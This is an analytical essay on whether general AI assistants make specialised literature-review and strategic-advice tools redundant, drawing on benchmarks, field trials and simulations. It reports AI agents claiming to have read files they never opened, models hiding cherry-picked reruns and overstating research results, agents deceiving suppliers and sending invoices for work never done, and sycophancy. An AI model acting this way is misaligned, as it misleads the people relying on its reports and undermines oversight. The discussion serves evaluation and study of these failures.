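GLM-5, a general model about ten times the size of OpenScholar's large model, beat the earlier specialised systems with a single prompt and ordinary keyword search. This supports the redundancy objection. OpenScholar searched an index of about 744 gigabytes, but *EMBL AI Librarian* cites evidence that a capable model can now do as well by trying several keyword searches.

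Librarian added another 7 to 11 points. Some of this gain may come from Europe PMC having different papers, but Librarian also helped in other tests. GPT-5.4 answered narrow biology questions about 8 points better with Librarian than with web search. On a five-point scale for organisation, coverage and relevance, GLM-5 scored 4.10 with keyword search, no better than OpenScholar's small model (4.18), but 4.90 with Librarian.

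The developers tested their own product and didn't compare it with the deep research modes on ScholarQABench. There seems to be no published comparison of the newest assistants with the current version of Elicit. The best guess for 2026 is that specialised search improves a general model's citations in the life sciences by 7 to 11 points. Better models overtook OpenScholar, but they don't make Librarian obsolete, because any new model can use it.

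A scaffold also helps agents combine evidence. In another test, agents had to say whether the literature supported, refuted or left uncertain each of 419 claims about how proteins interact. With the same search tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-prompt agent agreed with experts on 51% of claims, while a purpose-built pipeline called ProClaim agreed on 75%. Librarian raised these figures to 66% and 80%. But ProClaim may do better mainly because it keeps searching until it has enough evidence, which deep research modes already do.

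### What the reports leave out

Omissions are probably the largest remaining weakness. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects results from several benchmarks, including one that measures how much of the expected information a report contains. OpenAI's deep research mode scored 40% with o3, and Google's scored 35% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39% with Gemini 3 Pro. These models are now old, and a shorter report may leave some details out for good reason. Even so, a new generation of Gemini raised Google's score by only about four points.

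Finding the relevant papers is part of the problem. On a paper-finding test in *AstaBench*, the best specialised search agent scored 39.7 and GPT-5 in a simple loop scored 26.4. *SciExplore* (2026) tests how well agents find and integrate scientific information. Deep research modes consistently beat models with simpler search, but the best of them, OpenAI's, scored only 49% overall, and all the systems were weak at combining knowledge from across a whole domain.

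Even after finding a paper, an assistant may miss the information it needs. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on more than 1,900 biology research tasks. Web search greatly helped the models find facts in papers, patents and clinical trial records, but they did much worse when the answer was in a supplementary file or a specialised database. They read figures well when given the image, less well when they had to find the figure in the paper, and worse still when they also had to find the paper. A reviewer may need to check a supplementary file, database or figure to learn, for example, how many patients dropped out of a trial.

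*LABBench2* also tests how well models judge the quality of studies, using 100 systematic reviews. (A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question and records why it excluded some of them.) For each item, the model is given a research question and a study that experts had excluded, and has to identify their reason. This is a good test of whether a model can recognise a flaw, but the wording of each question reveals that there is one. A model could therefore do well on the test and still include bad studies in its own reviews.

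### Can a reader trust the references?

Current assistants still invent citations, though GPT-4o's rate doesn't show how often they do. Koellinger and Ugot report in *Zero hallucinated citations* that GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited on 100 questions from ScholarQABench, and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%. Their own product, SciWeave, invented none. This is weak evidence because a company was testing its rivals. The rates are also so high that the two models may have been citing from memory, which a deep research mode doesn't have to do.

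With search, the more common failure may be a real source that doesn't support the claim. The largest test of this comes from news. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers to questions about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, as described in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found:

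- a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers
- serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%
- major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%

These figures appear in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, published by AIB, a broadcasters' association. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice as many as any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Much of the 45% therefore reflects one product, and its developer could presumably fix some of these problems without a smarter model. The EBU and BBC say that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. No follow-up seems to have appeared in 2026, so it is unclear how far the rates have fallen. News organisations also have a commercial interest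 in these findings, since assistants compete with them for readers.

Readers also need to know what the assistant actually read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text documents, some with planted defects, and compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had done. In two-thirds of runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, or about half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. Runs with these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

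Most of these agents' users are programmers, who can often test the result, but someone who commissions a literature review usually can't. If an assistant claims to have screened 300 papers but opened only 180, its report will look the same as if it had opened them all, and a finding of "no evidence of harm" will mean much less than it seems to.

### Original research is harder

A review draws on published work, so readers may be able to find its errors by reading the same papers. An agent doing original research has to produce the evidence as well as report it.

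*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better method of post-training. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After correcting for that, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

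Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models recognised the problem in their logs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. The models also presented methods as new although they had based them on existing work.

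Newer models didn't clearly do better on this point. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing the human invention, which was probably in its training data, but its write-up gave no source for the method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2 out of 6 on one paper and 1 out of 6 on the other, both clear rejections. It handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help.

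An agent can evidently find good material and then fail to use it. The literature reviews impressed both graders, but the finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals (16 versus 52 in one case and 36 versus 69 in the other), and Kirgis and colleagues describe the finished papers' use of the literature as shallow.

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. The difference may be because Epoch's agents had a definite score to beat and so had more to gain from a lucky run. But after a few signals from inside a model failed to work, one agent in the Kirgis study concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

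The agents also had trouble expressing uncertainty. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human graders, but listed the serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One grader found the result so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. A long list of caveats does little to show readers which doubt could overturn the conclusion.

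Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, also acknowledges that the study's leaders are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, predicted a ceiling on AI forecasting. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

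Later evidence points the same way. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that, in an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers, 84% had integrity defects and none met all the scientists' criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

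### Which errors would a better model fix?

General AI progress has already automated much of the work of synthesis. An assistant can run searches, follow them up, extract facts from papers and write a readable summary, so a charity that built another tool for those steps would probably be wasting its money. Invented references should also become rare without special effort, because a program can easily check whether a paper exists.

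Omissions are declining more slowly. More computing power should help, since an assistant can run more searches and use more copies of itself to read the results, and specialised search tools like Librarian can help straight away. But it is hard to measure what assistants still miss, because that requires a complete list of the relevant studies. Systematic reviews provide such lists for some medical questions, but somebody would have to make one for a new question about AI policy.

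When NolanSmyth and colleagues let agents delegate work to other agents, coverage improved, but the reports were still misleading about what they covered. A simple scaffold could partly fix this by comparing the list of documents with the log and listing the ones the agent never opened. A small team or an AI company could add this now, without any advance in AI.

It is much harder to check whether an assistant was right to believe one study and dismiss another. AI companies could train models on the exclusion decisions in systematic reviews, and may well do so, at least for medicine. Outside medicine, far fewer experts write down why they rejected a study, so a general model has less to learn from.

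## Can general assistants give good strategic advice?

General assistants will recommend a strategy for almost anything, but there is little evidence that people who follow their advice get better results. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, GPT-4's advice made no clear difference on average. Newer models run a simulated business at a profit, but the best one earns only about a quarter of what a good strategy should earn. In simulated nuclear crises, models often change their recommendation when researchers ask the same question again.

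### Why strategic advice is hard to grade

A government might be deciding whether to offer China a deal over advanced AI. Its adviser has to work out what the deal is for, because preventing accidents and slowing a rival call for different terms. The adviser should also think of options nobody has proposed, such as a smaller agreement to report accidents, and predict how China, allied governments and the country's own legislature would react to each option. Most options will trade safety off against economic growth or military strength, so somebody has to decide how much each matters.

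The results of a strategic decision may take ten years to appear, and nobody will see what a different decision would have led to. Luck also makes the advice harder to grade. Suppose good advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. A researcher would need about 390 decisions with the advice and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Governments don't make that many comparable decisions about arms control, but a researcher can find nearly that many small businesses.

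### Advice for 640 businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice in a randomised trial, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 business owners in sectors such as food, farming and car washing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. From May to November 2023, half the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. Eighty per cent of participants had never used generative AI before.

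The trial found no statistically significant average effect on business performance. High performers did just over 15% better with the adviser, while low performers did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attributed the gap to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

The result for the two groups is less certain than a clear average effect would have been, because researchers can split a sample in many ways. The trial also used GPT-4, which is now a very old model. A current assistant would probably make fewer bad suggestions, which should most help the owners who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. But if the trial's result holds, the same advice can help one minister and harm another, and a better model would only partly fix that.

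### Letting the model run the business

A simulation gives much faster feedback than a field trial. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs:

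| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Models have improved a lot on *Vending-Bench*. In tests on the original version (Petersson, 2025), every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. By September 2026, the best model was multiplying its starting money by 31.

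Scores could still rise a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five years to reach $63,000. Both the target and the timeline are rough, since the $63,000 is a calculation and progress may not stay linear.

Newer models also don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, though the difference is within the margin of error for Opus 5's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. It recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. If the suspicion caused the small orders, the score may understate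 how well Fable 5.2 would do in a real business.

The benchmark doesn't test how models weigh goals against each other, because its instructions make the bank balance the only goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A government that took this sort of advice in a negotiation might gain in the first round but lose everyone's trust by the second.

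Models have done much worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test, begun on 30 November 2026, in which each business had $1,000. The models could not contact strangers to find customers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little, but a model that did nothing would have beaten it. The test is weak evidence that the models' strategies were bad, because it had no human competitors and few people could build a profitable company in three days either.

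A similar test did turn up some clearly bad decisions. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and they earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another agent chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. A sensible person would have rejected both plans, which is a reason to expect more from a model that advises a person than from one that acts alone.

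### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also put language models into simulated international crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models tended to escalate suddenly and without a predictable pattern, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

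In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

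The games are most useful as a test of how well models foresee others' reactions. In games without a deadline, the models usually predicted their opponents well. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost them all. With a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won 75% of its games, and its opponents were slow to anticipate the change. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the 11th of 12 turns and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

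A player trying to win a game may have good reason to refuse concessions, so these results don't show that the same models would advise a president to use nuclear weapons. But Payne also cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models directly for recommendations. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. For three models, the share rose when the researchers added sentences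 that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option.

Some of these changes in advice could be reasonable, since a threat to a country's survival is relevant, but the language of the question shouldn't affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models as strategic adviser to a fictional country, giving them all the same history and changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

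A simple scaffold could reduce the inconsistency by asking the model the same question several times, in different languages and with the options in different orders, and reporting how often each answer came up. This would at least warn the user when a recommendation was close to random. It wouldn't show whether GLM or ERNIE gives better advice, because the benchmark, though written by experts, has no correct answers to grade against.

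### Will strategy fall behind mathematics?

The computer scientist Wei Dai has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. Current training methods need either enormous amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback. Code and mathematics can provide one or both, but philosophy and long-range strategy provide neither. AI could therefore speed up science, technology and the manipulation of people well before it helps much with deciding how to respond.

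Dai's argument depends on models learning inefficiently. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis a thousand times to see which advice would have worked, even though historians can describe it in great detail.

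In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, Dai argues that strategy may be much easier to improve than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because it is continuous with simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train. Vending-Bench seems to be an example of the simpler kind. A model that learns from it not to depend on one supplier might also advise a government not to depend on one ally.

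On the forum LessWrong, Dai asked whether good judgement in fields with little data requires AI to learn as efficiently as people do. If it does, the same advance would make AI more capable at everything else, so work on better judgement might bring the dangerous period forward. A commenter replied that developers could avoid this by investing heavily in collecting data and feedback on good reasoning about messy questions, or by building extensive scaffolds that get better judgement out of existing models.

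Scaffolds and curated feedback both seem worth trying, and neither needs a more capable model. Scaffolds may help less with strategic advice than with forecasting, where builders can see from the scores which changes work. Curated feedback can teach a model to notice what experienced strategists notice, but those strategists disagree on the hardest questions.

### What the progress in mathematics proves

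Supporters of the redundancy objection can answer that people said similar things about mathematics, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades earlier than most AI researchers had expected. Experts could be just as wrong about strategy.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is decades away from giving strategic advice. It is a weaker reply to Dai, whose argument implies that AI will progress quickly in subjects with good feedback, such as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that work.

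Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a related case for optimism about AI progress in general, though it accepts that data shortages will slow progress. It distinguishes between too few examples, poor-quality examples, and no examples of the skill at all. For high-level strategy, the shortage is mostly of quality and coverage, so more text of the usual kind wouldn't help much. Even if Forethought is right, Dai's worry remains, because AI could automate AI research while still giving mediocre advice on treaties.

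The vending machine results are better evidence for the objection than the mathematics results. In about 19 months, models went from forgetting orders to running a business for a simulated year, and most or all of that improvement came from newer general models. Developers can build simulations of many other strategic problems and train models on them, so general progress will probably produce decent advice on pricing, negotiation and planning without special effort. The same argument does not extend to treaties and military crises, because a simulation of those can only be as good as its designers' guesses about how governments behave.

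### Would an honest adviser warn against a race?

Some people hope that good AI advisers would make the most dangerous period safer by advising against rushing into it. Dai imagines AI systems good enough at strategy to see that they don't know how to keep the next generation of AI safe, and that using AI to design ever better AI is therefore too dangerous. They might then help people arrange a global pause. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be holding back AI development quite a lot. Good advisers would presumably recommend roughly the same.

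Dai's plan assumes that these systems want to help. If they don't, better strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about whether getting good strategic advice from AI will take deliberate work. One thought better general reasoning would be enough, because an assistant could notice that the leading experts disagree sharply about the danger and conclude that anyone who doesn't want to take a large risk should slow down. Another also expected strategic skill to improve with general capability, but argued that well-founded trust in the advisers would not. Rival governments would need a way to check each other's advisers, which would require auditing and institutions that somebody has to build.

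A more basic objection is that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. An AI adviser that agrees with them may not change much. AI advisers could still make a difference if leaders in several countries consulted them and got the same advice, since each leader would have more reason to expect the others to hold back.

AI companies could also train models not to give these warnings. They have an obvious interest in models that don't advise customers to stop buying the next model or politicians to stop permitting it. One commenter on Dai's post worried that companies would use reinforcement learning to bias models against accurate assessments of the risk, and that it would work. Flattery could have a similar effect without any company intending it, if a model learns that users who are excited about a project dislike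 hearing that it is dangerous.

The companies' interests are mixed. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* points out that the big AI companies themselves promote the idea of deliberately slowing AI development. But a company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still prefer that its assistant not criticise its next release.

An auditor could test a model's advice for bias in favor of AI companies by giving it the same evidence of danger twice, once about an AI company and once about a chemical plant or a biology laboratory. If the model gave consistently less cautious advice about the AI company, with no good reason in the evidence, the auditor would have grounds to suspect its training. This test would be fairer than judging models by whether they recommend a pause, because a model that learned to urge caution in every case would be as useless as one that never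 did, and a government would soon ignore it. A small team could run the test on every new model now, without waiting to learn whether the advice was right.

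## Why does a chat assistant often show less judgement than its model is capable of?

Where there is a score, the size of the elicitation gap is a simple subtraction on the same questions:

Elicitation gap = score under the best known conditions − score in ordinary use

The gap can widen while the model stays the same, because somebody may find a better way to use it.

Post-training leaves assistants inclined to agree with the user. Companies want them to stay neutral on contested questions, and often limit how long they think to save money. The assistant usually knows little about the user's situation, and users rarely ask for a probability or for the case against their own plan. The redundancy objection holds only if all of these problems shrink as models improve. Thinking time looks likely to increase, but flattery has hardly changed since 2024.

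### Where the agreement comes from

Researchers call an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". The usual explanation is that companies train models on people's approval, and people approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model praised almost anything users proposed. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the trials seemed to like it.

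Approval is probably only part of the story. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The earliest were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the latest were finished assistants. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions, suggested a wrong answer, and measured two quantities:

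- Lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)
- Push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the push from the user's opinion is at least as large as the lead of the model's own answer, with both measured in log-odds. Suppose the model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%. The lead is ln(3), or 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes its answer. If post-training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, the lead is 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model then looks more independent, even though the user's opinion shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

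Base models already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, which is sensible. But they mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason. After the same reply, released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

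Naming an alternative answer swayed the models even more. When the user said "I think the answer is B" before the model had answered, post-trained models followed the wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions they would otherwise have got right. The range rose to 61% to 100% when the user said it after the model had answered.

In the Tülu-3 family of models, this habit was strongest after the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers. Training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. So approval can't be the only cause, and the details of the training matter a lot. The released version of Qwen2.5 switched to a named alternative on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, a smaller share than its base model did.

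The models in the main tests were small and fairly old, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A current assistant might well resist pressure better. But the Qwen result suggests that a company can train an assistant to resist pressure without waiting for a smarter model.

### Does flattery lead people astray?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, whose results were more encouraging than most researchers expected. The experiment gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some chatted with an ordinary assistant (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), some with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some didn't chat at all.

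The ordinary assistant flattered users. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Even so, chatting with the ordinary assistant brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made users more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the assistant to drive people further apart.

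Conlon and Schwardmann think users pick up useful information and discount the flattery. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less. A defender of the redundancy objection can fairly say that an imperfect assistant still helps.

Flattery may still do harm, because people don't fully discount it. They converged much less with the more sycophantic version of the assistant, and more when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments. An assistant that flattered less than today's might therefore improve decisions more, though the experiment didn't test one. Participants became more confident on subjective tasks too, where there was no way to check whether they had chosen better.

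Other studies are less encouraging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. In one of the Cheng team's experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, people were less willing to patch up a quarrel after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to one told not to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this doesn't tell us how either group would have behaved with no AI. They also cite work by Batista and Griffiths suggesting that AI can worsen confirmation bias in a classic test in which people try to discover a hidden rule, a task closer to an analyst's work than settling a quarrel is.

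For the redundancy objection, the trend in models' bias towards the user's side may matter more than its present level. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent each task twice, once with the user leaning each way, so a model that simply favoured the better option would have come out balanced. Every model favoured the user's side. The trend in this bias since 2024 has been almost flat, at −0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.77). Asking three of the models to reason more, or to reason less, changed the bias by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

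These tests accessed the models through APIs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) suggests that the apps may behave somewhat differently, but the difference would have to be large to turn a flat line into a steep decline.

### Too sure, or not sure enough?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) has the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was less than 1 percentage point before post-training and about 7 points afterwards.

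Yao and colleagues found something similar in their open models. Post-training multiplied the lead, in log-odds, of the model's preferred answer over its runner-up by between two and twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two options. Doubling the lead raises that to 84%, and multiplying it by five raises it to 99%. If the model is still right only 70% of the time, it is now badly overconfident. The released models typically put between 89% and 100% on their chosen answer, well above their accuracy.

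It is unclear whether this persists in frontier models, because the comparison requires a version of the model from before post-training, which companies rarely release for their best models.

Indirect evidence from forecasting points the other way. In 2025 o3's forecasts were too close to 50%, but newer models' forecasts no longer seem to need correcting for this. This is consistent with the exam results, which concern the probability a model assigns to an answer letter such as B, rather than the probability it writes down after weighing the news. Advice mostly depends on the written probability. General progress seems to have repaired most of any damage, at least for short-range forecasts.

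### The same model with more time to think

Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament provides the cleanest measurement of an elicitation gap in forecasting. Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt, each in a standard version and a version set to reason more. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.004.

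Three of the pairs had both versions' scores published in full:

| Model | Standard | More reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 | 2.2 |

These are peer scores, so a gain of 6.8 points is like assigning the actual outcome a probability of 53.5% instead of 50%. GPT-5.1 is the most favorable example, and its high-effort version was probably a bit lucky, since it came first among all of Metaculus's bots. The eight pairs also answered the same questions, as Metaculus notes, so they aren't eight independent tests. If long thought happened to help on this season's questions, all the pairs would have benefited. Still, the high-effort version scored higher in all eight pairs, which is hard to dismiss.

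The older o3 scored 8.46, ahead of the standard versions of both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The margins of error overlap, but a user who switched from o3 to either newer model on its standard setting may have got no better forecasts.

Most people don't change such settings. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using a reasoning model on a given day. This rose to 7% within days of the launch of GPT-5, which turned reasoning on automatically for some requests. The rise is good evidence for the redundancy objection, because millions of people got more reasoning without asking for it, but 93% of free users still went without it on any given day.

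### Missing context

Besides the news, Metaculus gives its bots some background and the exact rules for settling each question, while a chat user might type only one sentence.

Public news may be the less important part of what is missing. In the same tournament, eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different research setups, including none. The bot with the standard news service averaged 3.23 points, and its margin of error overlapped with that of the bot with no research. This is a noisy result from one older model, and it would be odd if news were worthless for predicting events.

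Private facts should matter more for strategic advice, although there are few good measurements. Suppose a minister asks whether to offer a rival government a deal, but doesn't mention that the finance ministry has already refused to pay for inspectors. The assistant can't discover this by reasoning or searching, but it could ask, as a good human adviser would.

However, more context can also make an assistant more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* studies personalisation alongside preference data as a source of sycophancy. A year of stored conversations contains the user's constraints, but it also contains many of the user's opinions, which the assistant can then agree with.

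### Neutrality, and forecasts as opinions

Companies also hold their assistants back on purpose. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refrain, as a civil servant would, from volunteering opinions on hot-button issues. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander traces the industry's caution to customers' sensitivity to political bias and to a few well-publicised mishaps at Google and xAI.

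He thinks this caution is mostly good, since people don't want an essay-writing tool that preaches. But it also keeps the assistant from giving its own judgement on the disputed questions where careful thought would be most useful. At best, he writes, the assistant says it has no opinion, and at worst it infers the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeats it.

Alexander proposes letting assistants hold opinions in the form of forecasts. An assistant asked how to vote would describe what is likely to happen under each candidate, including the chance of a recession, and leave the user to decide which future is better. If asked whether to marry someone, it might put the chance of divorce within five years at 85%. The company would choose whichever method of reasoning predicts best on a public benchmark and accept the resulting opinions, so it would not have to choose the assistant's beliefs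 itself.

This idea is attractive because it replaces an argument about whose views the machine should have with a contest that anyone can inspect. It would work best for short-range factual disputes and less well for the voting example, which is a causal question.

An assistant could also be biased in what it chooses to forecast. If it reported each candidate's effect on inflation but not on carbon emissions, its forecasts could all be accurate and still tilt the user's vote. The user could partly fix this by naming the outcomes they care about before seeing any numbers.

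Alexander expects different companies' assistants to disagree sometimes because of bias, government pressure or accidents of training data. He would settle these disputes with prediction markets in which the AI systems bet against one another. That seems elaborate for everyday advice, but a government might want something similar before relying on one company's model.

### One question, asked two ways

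Users can close some of the gap themselves. Here is an illustration, in which the replies and all the numbers are invented.

An official tells an assistant that her ministry is excited about proposing an agreement with a rival government to report serious AI accidents to each other, and asks whether it's a good idea. The assistant's reply is accurate, but she learns almost nothing from it. It calls the proposal a promising and timely step, lists four benefits, mentions that trust could be a challenge, and suggests consulting stakeholders.

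Her colleague asks about the same plan without saying who likes it. He asks for the base rate, the strongest case on each side, and a probability that both governments sign within two years. This time the assistant works through the following:

| Step | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Of 40 similar proposals between rivals, 8 led to a signed agreement | 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 |
| Case for: both countries have just had a serious accident | Triples the odds, to 3 to 4 |
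| Case against: the rival's army opposes sharing information | Halves the odds, to 3 to 8 |
| Chance that both governments sign | 3/11, or 27% |
| Chance that both report honestly if they sign | 60% |
| Chance of an agreement that works | 27% × 60%, or 16% |

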